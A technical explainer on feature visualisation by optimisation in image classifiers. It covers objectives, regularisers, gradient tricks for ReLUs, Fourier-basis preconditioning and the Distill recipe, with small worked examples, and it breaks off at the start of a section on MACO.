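# Feature visualisation by optimisation: choosing what to maximise, and why some images mix several objects

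## What feature visualisation is and what it looks at

Feature visualisation is a method for studying what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part of the network and uses optimisation to build an input, usually an image, that makes this part respond strongly. Some authors call it activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in the online journal Distill, gives a well-known example. The network was GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which assigns photographs to classes such as "banana" or "dumbbell". Its developers had trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah and colleagues chose unit 11 in layer mixed4a and started from an image of random noise. The optimisation then changed the pixels step by step to raise the unit's response, until a structured pattern replaced the noise.

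Researchers use feature visualisation to learn what kind of input drives a unit in general. A heat map instead marks the regions of one given photograph that contributed most to the network's output for that photograph. Olah and colleagues call this second method attribution; "saliency map" is another common name. They warn that some of the older literature used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

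Heat maps and class images rest on the same calculation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For the heat map, they took a photograph, computed how much a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displayed the size of those numbers. This takes a single backward pass through the network. For the class image, they started with a blank image and used the same kind of numbers to adjust its pixels over many steps, until the class score was high. The heat map may show that a dog's face mattered more than the lawn in one photograph. The class image is an attempt to show what a picture with a much higher dog score would look like, which the heat map cannot do.

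### The parts of an image classifier

An image enters a classifier as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights, which are the values that training adjusts, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer.

Most work on feature visualisation concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer contains a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, e.g. 3 pixels high, 3 pixels wide and 3 colours deep, with 27 weights in total. The layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation at the next position. The layer applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative sums with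 zero. The results, called activations, form a map across the image, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

A layer with 256 filters produces 256 such maps, called channels. All the numbers in a channel come from the same weights applied at different spatial positions. Strictly, a neuron is just one of those numbers, identified by its layer, horizontal and vertical position, and channel. Many authors use the word more loosely for a whole channel. The caption to the GoogLeNet example uses the word "neuron", but "unit 11" gives no position and so refers to a channel, and Olah and colleagues say they targeted channels for most of the images in their article. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

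A neuron in the first layer depends only on the few pixels under its filter. A neuron in the second layer depends on a patch of first-layer neurons and, through them, on a wider patch of pixels. With two layers of 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the wider patch measures 5 by 5 pixels. This patch is the neuron's receptive field, and pixels outside it have no effect on the neuron. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest or the average value in each small window, make receptive fields grow faster. The patterns that neurons respond to also become more complex with depth. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes the usual order for networks that recognise objects: edges and blobs near the input, then textures, then parts of objects and finally whole objects.

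The last layer has one output per class. The network of Simonyan and colleagues is a typical case from the early 2010s. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units come next, in which every unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer before. The final layer has 1,000 units for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. The raw scores of this final layer are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

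$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit falls to 0, the probability of the first class rises to about 0.79, although its logit is still 2.

Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, which the layers update in turn. From the first layer, these updates can use information from every other patch, so even a first-layer neuron has the whole image as its receptive field, as Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues point out in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022).

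### Gradients with respect to the image

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast a result changes when that number changes slightly. In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights and the result is a measure of error on the training images, which stay fixed. Feature visualisation keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the image instead, so the gradient lists how much the activation of the target, the chosen part of the network, would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. CaffeNet, the network in most of the examples of Nguyen and colleagues, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so this gradient has 154,587 entries. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient.

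For a first-layer neuron the matter is simple. Before the non-linear function, its activation is a weighted sum of pixels, $w \cdot x + b$, and the gradient is $w$ whatever the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, drew the consequence that the best image of a given overall intensity is proportional to the filter itself. One can look at the weights and skip the optimisation. Deeper in the network this no longer works, because the activation is a non-linear function of the pixels and the gradient changes whenever the image does. Erhan and colleagues therefore stated the task as a search:

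$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

In this formula, $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ is the fixed weights and $x$ is the image. The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ keeps the image's overall intensity constant. Without such a limit, one could increase a linear unit's activation indefinitely by turning up the contrast. The search takes small steps along the gradient, recomputing it after each step, and may stop at a local peak that is lower than the highest one.

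### Searching a dataset instead

An easier way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. These dataset examples tend to be varied. The search also turns up images that activate the unit only moderately, whereas optimisation normally produces a single extreme case.

Erhan and colleagues were already dissatisfied in 2009 with searching for the examples that most activate a unit. It is unclear how many examples to keep or how to find what they have in common, and often only part of each example causes the activation. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this last problem with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where you can't tell from the photograph alone whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. They add that the most informative image may be missing from the collection. It is common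 to look at the nine images that activate the unit most, but all nine may belong to just one of several kinds of input that activate it.

More recently, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) measured part of the problem in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They studied a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and examined features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary models that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually interpret such features from the image patches where the activation is highest. For a feature labelled "Despair", the highest activation was on a patch of floor in the background, but tracing it back to the input showed that patches of spilled pills were responsible. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of every layer by hand and found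 that the share with this kind of mismatch peaked at about 14% in layer 22, though they concede that such manual review is subjective. Their remedy was also a better heat map, so the result is stronger evidence against a naive reading of dataset examples than it is for optimisation.

Optimisation starts from an image that contains neither the bird nor the branch, and each step adds only what raises the activation. If the unit responds only to birds, the gradient will not add a branch. For example, Ghiasi and colleagues optimised an image for one transformer feature, and the result looked like gravel, while the ImageNet photograph with the strongest activation showed a lizard on a gravel road. A map of the activations across that photograph was bright on the stones and dark on the lizard, which is consistent with the optimised image.

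However, the method isolates what causes the network to respond, which may be something that merely accompanied the object in the training photographs. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suspected the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, though they don't report checking the training set. If they were right, arms had become part of what raises the dumbbell score, and the image accurately showed a flaw in the network.

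Because of this freedom, the images may be unreal. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, optimised without further constraint, that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like noise to a person. Even recognisable results can lie far outside the range of photographs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) worked with a model that predicts human brain activity from the activations of a video network. They optimised an image for the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. The image contained eyes, a nose and a mouth, and produced a predicted response of about 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a portrait photograph. The comparison uses only one portrait, but a fourfold gap is hard to explain by an unlucky choice of photograph. Bladon and Bent interpret the gap as a sign that the optimiser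 had found a "super-stimulus" rather than a typical face.

Both methods are useful because the optimised image suggests what might cause the activation, and the real photographs show whether that suggestion holds for inputs the network would actually receive. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore printed every optimised image next to the photographs with the highest activations.

### History

Nguyen and colleagues describe a precedent for the idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Researchers studying an artificial network don't have to guess at candidate images, because they can use the gradient. Erhan and colleagues did this in 2009 and coined the term "activation maximization". Their networks were small by later standards and learned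 without labels, from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, where the labels showed which class each output unit stood for. The method became widely known in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*. Besides optimising for single classes, Mordvintsev and colleagues fed in ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, so that animals appeared in clouds. Two weeks later they released example code as *DeepDream* (2015), the name that has stuck. The Distill article of 2017 collected the tricks developed by then, and came with open-source code and an optimised image for every channel of GoogLeNet.

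Feature visualisation needed some adaptation for vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues tested 38 of them in 2022 and got readable images from the feed-forward layers, where the main model in their study has 3,072 numbers per patch. The method failed on the keys, queries and values, where the same model has only 768 numbers per patch and the images filled with noise-like patterns. They suspect that these narrower layers pack too many concepts into each number, which would also jumble the images. Recent papers still use the method on transformers. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a transformer with random weights as a control, to confirm that the patterns come from training. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) follows the same three neurons through 12 passes of one repeated block, and the optimised images change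 from simple textures to more structured patterns.

Researchers have also moved from visualising neurons to visualising the features of sparse autoencoders. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, optimised an image for one such feature in ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. Starting from noise, the image developed round shapes and then the dimpled texture of golf balls. *ADAPT* (2026) extends the approach to language models by optimising a text prompt. Feature visualisation has worked less well on medical images so far. Carloni obtained encouraging results on natural images, but on medical images a classifier's accuracy could rise while the optimised images became harder to interpret. The remedies he tried did not solve the problem.

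## Running the optimisation from noise

Most authors now state the task with one formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the objective, which measures the target's response to the image $x$. $R(x)$ is the regulariser, a penalty that grows with properties the researcher doesn't want in the image, such as extreme contrast. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote the task in this form in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). The fixed intensity that Erhan and colleagues imposed in 2009 is a limiting case, where $R(x)$ is zero for images of that intensity and infinite for all others.

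Nguyen and colleagues give this rule for each step of the search:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The two step sizes, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, set how much each step favours a higher activation over a lower penalty. In practice, Yosinski and colleagues took a step based on the activation alone and then applied an operation $r$ to the whole image, so that $x$ became $r(x + \epsilon_1\, \partial a / \partial x)$. The operation might shrink every pixel value by a small percentage or blur the image slightly. This method is more general because some useful operations don't correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

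In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
freeze the network's weights
x = random noise
repeat for a set number of steps:
    run x forward through the network as far as the target
    a = objective(target's response)
    g = gradient of a with respect to x    # backpropagation
    x = x + step_size * g
    x = r(x)                               # e.g. rescale, shrink or blur
    record a
return x
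```

The layers after the target don't affect its response, so the program can skip them. The core of the method has barely changed since 2009. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran essentially this loop on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The main difference is that they adjusted the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels.

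### A linear neuron worked by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a neuron has weights (3, 4) and no bias. The neuron's activation is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, so the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The image must keep a length of 1, and the search starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1.

The first activation is 3. The first step adds 0.1 × (3, 4) and moves the image to (1.3, 0.4), which has length 1.36. Dividing by this length brings the image back to length 1, at about (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is 4.04. The next steps repeat the calculation:

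| Step | Image after rescaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| 4 | (0.74, 0.67) | 4.91 |
| 5 | (0.70, 0.72) | 4.96 |

The activation tends to 5 and the image to (0.6, 0.8), which is the weight vector divided by its own length.

Without the rescaling, every step would add 2.5 to the activation and the search would never end. The choice of bound also affects the answer. If each pixel may take any value from −1 to 1, the best image is (1, 1), with an activation of 7. Both pixels are then at full brightness, so the image no longer shows that the second weight is larger. Replacing the hard limit with a penalty of $2.5\,\|x\|^2$ gives (0.6, 0.8) again, and a weaker penalty gives the same pattern at higher contrast.

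### Local peaks and the starting image

The linear neuron has a single peak, and the search reaches it from almost any start. A deep network can have many. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, show with a one-pixel example how little it takes to create a second one. Their function is

$$f(x) = L(x) + L(-0.2x)$$

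where $L$ leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, and $x$ runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If the pixel starts anywhere above zero, the gradient is positive and the pixel climbs to white, where $f$ is 0.98. If it starts below zero, the gradient is negative and the pixel slides to black, where $f$ is only 0.1. Gradient ascent can't cross from black to white, because $f$ would first have to fall. When a sum of such functions covers a whole image, each pixel ends up black or white depending on its starting value, and the result looks like a high-contrast copy of the starting noise.

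Given this, Erhan and colleagues found a surprising result. They studied deep belief nets, in which each layer learns a probability model of the activations in the layer below, and stacked denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore its input after random corruption. They trained both kinds of network, each with three hidden layers, on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits and on 100,000 small patches of natural images.

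For each unit in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues drew every starting pixel at random between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient until the activation had almost stopped rising. After every step, they rescaled the pixel values so that the image's norm matched the dataset average. Restricting the digit images to valid pixel values gave worse results.

Erhan and colleagues repeated the search from nine random starts. Most led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close to each other. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, and the pattern usually activated its own unit most strongly. Each unit seemed to have one dominant peak that was easy to find.

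In the same study, Erhan and colleagues found that the runs no longer converged to a single image when they enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20. They suspected that the larger patches were too varied for one simple pattern to represent a unit.

Six years later, Yosinski and colleagues saw more variety in a network nearly identical to AlexNet, the convolutional classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They showed images from four random starts for each selected channel. The images for a channel differed more in later layers, with a large jump at the first fully connected layer. They interpreted this as a sign that later units tolerate more changes in their input. They picked the examples by hand to show this diversity, so the examples don't show how common large differences are. They also found that one could guess the class of nearly every output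 unit from a set of its images, which suggests that the runs for one class differed more in arrangement than in subject.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues, who all worked on the 2015 study, nevertheless states that different random starts often converge to similar results. Both observations can be true, because two images of dog faces in different positions could be called similar or different.

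Linse and colleagues argue that the 2009 finding doesn't carry over to modern networks, which have more layers, larger inputs and different non-linear functions. Their evidence, which is partly indirect, includes toy functions like the one above and an experiment in which an altered gradient led to higher activations in ResNet18. The experiment shows that ordinary ascent had not reached the best image, but a search can miss the best image and still give the same result from every starting point.

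The 2009 finding is therefore reliable only for small networks and small images. For a modern classifier, it is safer to run the search from several starting points. If the results differ, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Showing them all loses the least information, because an average of different arrangements is likely to be a blur, and the image with the highest activation may show only one of the things that activate the unit.

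### Choosing the start, the step and the number of steps

The optimisation usually starts from random noise because noise contains no object. A photograph is a poor start because the search can raise the activation with changes too small to see, so the result looks like the photograph and reveals little about the target. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after such changes. Some researchers start from an average of several photographs to steer the search towards one kind of input.

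Optimisation can also start from a blank image, but that produces only one run, whereas each new draw of noise gives a new one. What counts as blank depends on the network's preprocessing. Yosinski and colleagues subtract the average training image first, so an input of zeros corresponds to that average rather than to black. The post *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* includes a run that starts from black.

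*Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020), a short tutorial for the Keras software library, shows that a working version needs few decisions. The starting image is 180 by 180 pixels of grey with faint noise. The objective is the average activation of one channel in the middle of ResNet50V2, another convolutional classifier, excluding positions near the border. At each of 30 steps, the program scales the gradient to length 1, multiplies it by 10 and adds it to the image.

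This loop has no penalty or rescaling, so only the number of steps limits how far the image can move. Thirty steps of length 10 can move it a distance of at most 300. Spread over its 97,200 pixel values, that is a typical change of about 1 per value, while real inputs range from −1 to 1. With 3,000 steps, the same code could produce pixel values far outside that range.

The tutorial scales the gradient because gradients vary greatly in size across networks and layers. A step size that works for one target may be far too small for another, or large enough to overshoot the maximum. Scaling gives every step the same length, so only its direction depends on the network. Linse and colleagues did the same, with steps of length 25 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Erhan and colleagues used unscaled gradients, but found that one step size suited all the units of a layer.

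Adam, an optimiser most researchers know from training networks, adjusts the steps using running averages of the gradient and of its square for each adjustable number. The first average acts like momentum, keeping the search moving through small fluctuations. The second lengthens the steps for numbers whose gradients have been small and shortens them for numbers whose gradients have been large. Olah and colleagues used Adam for the images in *Feature Visualization*.

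| Work | Network | Starting image | Step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | Deep belief net, denoising autoencoder | Uniform noise | Unscaled gradient, then rescaling of the image | Until the activation almost stops rising |
| fchollet | ResNet50V2 | Grey with faint noise | Length 10 | 30 |
| Linse and colleagues | ResNet18 | Grey with Gaussian noise | Length 25 | 10 or 500 for measurements, 2,500 for images |
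| Zhu and Cangelosi | Three convolutional networks, one transformer | Random frequency strengths | Unscaled gradient | 1,000 |

The numbers of steps differ by a factor of more than 80, and this choice affects the scores reached. In the ResNet18 experiment, ordinary ascent raised the average class score to about 40 after 10 steps and about 300 after 500. A recognisable pattern may still appear early, and the code in *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* takes only 10 steps in one example. The post also compares one of its images with the image for the same channel in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of optimised images. The two images were not identical, but the post's author judged that they clearly showed the same feature.

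### When the gradient is zero at the start

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which can leave the search stuck at its starting point. Suppose the neuron with weights (3, 4) has a ReLU after it and the search starts at (−1, 0). The weighted sum is −3, so the output is 0. A small change to either pixel leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the image never changes.

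This problem is more likely when the objective is a single neuron than when it is the average over a channel, because a positive activation at any one position in the channel is enough to give the search a direction.

The simplest remedy is to maximise the value before the ReLU. In the example, the gradient is then (3, 4) again, and the weighted sum rises from −3.00 to −0.62 and then to 1.77. Erhan and colleagues had also maximised the weighted sum plus the bias, although their units used a sigmoid, a smooth curve that flattens at both ends. The tutorial for Lucid, the open-source library that accompanied the Distill article, selects its targets from a layer named "mixed4a_pre_relu".

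This doesn't help if the blockage is in an earlier layer. Lucid therefore has a second remedy, which changes how the gradient passes through a ReLU. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* contains a PyTorch version, which leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, the program first computes the ordinary gradient at the ReLU layer and uses it if any entry for the image is nonzero. If all entries are zero, the program lets the gradient through to units with negative inputs, but only where the resulting step would push those inputs up towards zero.

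The program does this only for the first 16 steps and then returns to the ordinary ReLU. In the two-pixel example, it would use the altered gradient for two steps, until the weighted sum became positive. The rest of the search follows the network's true gradient, so the final image still comes from climbing the original function.

Linse and colleagues go further and alter the gradient throughout the run. Their method, ProxyGrad, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but treats the slope on the negative side of every ReLU as a small positive number in the backward pass, so units that are switched off can still influence the direction of the step. On ResNet18, this raised the average class score from about 40 to about 50 after 10 steps, and from about 300 to about 330 after 500. With mild blurring and small rotations between steps, the scores after 500 steps were about 130 with ProxyGrad and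 100 without. The gain is moderate and depends on the slope. At a slope of 0.3, well above the best setting, animal faces appeared in the image for the class "poncho". Linse and colleagues suspect that a part of the network that processes faces dominated the altered gradient. A researcher who saw only this image might wrongly conclude that the network associates ponchos with animals.

### Reading the activation curve

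The easiest way to check a run is to plot the objective after each step, which gives an activation curve. In the two-pixel example, the activation rises by 1.04, 0.52, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.05, so the curve starts steeply and flattens near the peak. If the curve stays at exactly zero, a ReLU is probably blocking the gradient. Large jumps up and down usually mean the steps are too long, though randomly shifting or rotating the image between steps also makes the curve jagged.

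When an image is optimised to activate part of a deep network, an activation curve that looks flat is weak evidence that the search has reached a peak. Olah and colleagues found that the activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and concluded that the search had not converged and was moving very slowly. Plotting the number of steps on a logarithmic scale makes such slow progress visible.

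The curve also doesn't show whether the final activation is high compared with those from real images. Checking this requires running a large set of photographs through the network with the same objective, without the penalty $R(x)$, and recording the highest value. Suppose the best photograph gives 12 and the optimised image gives 9. Higher activations are then possible, so the search has stopped too early or at a low peak, or its bound is too strict. In that case, the optimised image is a poor guide to what the target responds to most.

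It is normal for the optimised image to reach a higher value than every photograph, because the search can leave the range of real images. If the value is several times higher, the image is likely to exaggerate, as with the "super-stimulus" that Bladon and Bent found for the face area. The comparison should use the pixel values that the network received, because the network may respond differently to the displayed version. The Keras tutorial, for example, resets the contrast and crops the edges before it displays an image.

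Activation values are comparable only for the same target under the same settings. In the Lucid tutorial, channel 476 of layer mixed4a reached 1,151 after 512 steps and channel 465 reached 1,785, but the two channels may simply work on different scales. Changing the settings can alter the value even more. By default, Lucid shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly at random before each step to suppress noise. With only random shifts of up to two pixels, channel 476 reached 1,853, and with no random changes it reached 2,420. Choosing settings by the highest activation would therefore favour the run with no protection against noise.

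## Keeping the image from filling with noise

Without a regulariser, the loop usually ends in an image that activates the target strongly but contains nothing a person would recognise. Speckles and fine grids cover the image. These patterns are high-frequency, meaning that the brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance. Olah and colleagues still got noise after tuning the step size carefully. In long runs they also saw some of what the unit detects, but the fine patterns dominated the image.

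### Why noise activates the target

An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to them can together change a neuron's activation a lot. Suppose a linear neuron receives all 154,587 values of a CaffeNet image, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, in no visible order. Raising each value by 0.01 where the weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where the weight is negative, adds only 0.0001 to the activation per value but about 15.5 in total. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the activation by about 0.04. The gradient gives the right sign for every value, so the search finds this noisy pattern at the first step. A deep network behaves roughly linearly when the changes to the image are small.

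Adversarial examples, like the school bus that a network labelled "ostrich" after invisible changes, depend on the same sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues use the terms "fooling" and "rubbish" examples for unrecognisable images that strongly activate a unit. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note that the high-frequency patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial changes, as one would expect if the two problems share a cause.

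The network's architecture also contributes. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, which means that the filter moves two pixels at a time and so halves the width and height of the map. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example of what this does to the gradient. They apply the following filter with a stride of 2 to an image of ones, and add up the outputs:

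$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so its gradient is that single weight. In a 4-by-4 corner of the image, the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every ascent step brightens three pixels in each block of four and darkens the fourth, which soon produces a grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so that part of the image would brighten evenly. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) described such grids both in images that neural networks generate and in the gradients of strided convolutions.

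Max-pooling has a similar effect, because only the position with the largest value in each window receives any gradient. Average pooling divides the gradient equally across the window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the high frequencies in ResNet50's gradients jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the jumps come largely from the architecture rather than from training. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the high frequencies fell clearly. They were studying heat maps, but feature visualisation follows the same gradient.

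The grid isn't a calculation error, and Herdt and colleagues think strided networks probably do rely on some pixels more than others. But the grid doesn't seem necessary for good classification. When they replaced most of the strided convolutions in ResNet50 with a smoother form of downsampling, trained to imitate the original layers, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. Olah and colleagues consider strided convolutions and pooling an important part of the explanation, but say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

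### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

Researchers first tried to make noise expensive. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a total variation penalty in 2015, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple version for one colour is

$$R(x) = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \bigl( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the sum is 5. For 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which is a clean edge, it is only 1. The penalty therefore favours plain regions with a few boundaries. It also discourages fur, mesh and other fine textures, even where the target really responds to them.

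Another approach is to use a slight blur as the operation $r$ in the loop. Its effect is easiest to see with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A blur multiplies the magnitude (strength) of each wave by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller for higher frequencies. A step against a penalty on the squared magnitude would also shrink each wave by a fixed factor, so blurring is equivalent to a squared penalty that grows with frequency, as Olah and colleagues point out.

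Suppose the blur keeps 99% of a slow wave and 50% of a fast one at each step, and the gradient then adds 1 to both. The slow wave levels off at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the fast one at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Edges also contain high frequencies, so blurring softens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which Tyka used in 2016, averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, so it blurs edges less. Penalising extreme pixel values addresses a different fault, excessive contrast, but does little to reduce high-frequency noise.

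### Shifting, rotating and scaling the image at random

Fine noise works only if it lines up exactly with the network's filters and strides. Researchers can therefore suppress it by moving the image slightly before each step and looking for an image that activates the target on average:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\bigl[a(\tau(x))\bigr]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation, such as a shift by a few pixels, and $T$ is the set from which the program draws it. In practice, each step uses one draw, and the averaging happens over many steps.

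For the 2-by-2 filter, a shift of one pixel moves the grid in the gradient by one pixel. Over the four possible offsets, each pixel receives 1 three times and −1 once. The average is 0.5 at every pixel, so the grid disappears. Herdt and colleagues removed the grid from their heat maps by averaging four shifted copies of the gradient.

Rotation and scaling disturb the noise further. In an image 224 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves a point at the middle of an edge by almost 10 pixels, and scaling by 1.05 moves it by more than 5. Either change misaligns a pattern that repeats every two pixels, but the network still responds to an eye or a wheel in much the same way. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the random shifts in 2015, and Olah and colleagues later found that even small transformations were very effective.

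The method works less well in deeper networks. Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that these need more and larger transformations. They report that Olah and colleagues' approach, which worked on networks like VGG, failed on modern architectures no matter how many transformations they added.

### Optimising in a decorrelated Fourier basis

Several researchers blurred the gradient instead of the image. This slows the growth of high frequencies, but they can still build up if the gradient consistently pushes towards them. Olah and colleagues explain blurring the gradient as a case of preconditioning, rewriting the problem in different variables so that gradient ascent follows a better path.

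Instead of pixels, they optimised the coefficients $z$ of the waves, with a fixed scale $w$ for each frequency:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies each coefficient by its own scale. Slow waves are much stronger than fast ones in photographs, so the scales $w$ are larger for slow waves.

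If an image is made of one slow and one fast wave, with strengths $s$ and $f$, and the activation rises at a rate of 1 with each, ordinary ascent with a step size of 1 adds 1 to both. Ascent can instead adjust $u$ and $v$, where $s = u$ and $f = 0.1v$. By the chain rule, the gradient is then 1 for $u$ and 0.1 for $v$, so a step adds 1 to $u$ and 0.1 to $v$. This adds 1 to $s$ but only 0.01 to $f$, so the fast wave grows a hundred times more slowly than the slow one.

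Any image that was a peak in pixels is still a peak in the new variables, with the same activation. The slope along $v$ is always 0.1 times the slope along $f$, so one is zero exactly when the other is. But if there are many peaks, a search that builds up the slow waves first may climb a different one. Even if it climbs the same peak, a search of limited length will stop at a different point on the way.

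Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, mostly as brightness changes. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set, collected them in a matrix $C$, and used a Cholesky decomposition to find a matrix $L$ with $C = LL^\top$. The optimisation then adjusts three uncorrelated numbers $c$ at each position and computes the pixel's colour as $Lc$, so that ordinary changes in brightness are easy and garish colour contrasts develop more slowly.

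The resulting images looked much better to Olah and colleagues and developed faster, though they warn that different settings make a fair comparison hard. They couldn't tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. Long runs progress slowly, as noted earlier, which suggests that the basis only speeds up the search. But it also seemed to reduce high frequencies even with every other regulariser off. If no run ever reaches its peak, both observations could have the same cause.

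### The Distill settings

Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier basis with random transformations for most images in their article. In pseudocode, the recipe is:

```
z = random coefficients, in decorrelated colours
repeat 2,560 times:
    x = inverse Fourier transform of w * z, converted to RGB
    y = x with 16 pixels of padding on each side
    shift y at random by up to 16 pixels
    scale y by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
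    rotate y by a whole number of degrees from -5 to 5
    shift y at random by up to 8 pixels
    crop the padding from y
    a = objective(target's response to y)
    update z with Adam, learning rate 0.05, to raise a
return x
```

The network receives the transformed copy $y$, while the program updates the coefficients of the untransformed image. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the crop, rotation and other operations to $z$. The padding prevents artefacts at the edges. The five scales and eleven angles give 55 combinations, and the two shifts multiply that number many times over, so the network almost never receives the same view twice.

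These settings were chosen for GoogLeNet and are a sensible starting point for convolutional networks of that generation.

### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

To investigate why the recipe fails on newer networks, Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to optimise ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, then averaged the magnitudes of the waves. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Images optimised for older networks such as LeNet and VGG didn't have this excess. They suggest that the scale $w$, which only slows the growth of high-frequency waves, is no longer enough to limit them in very deep networks.

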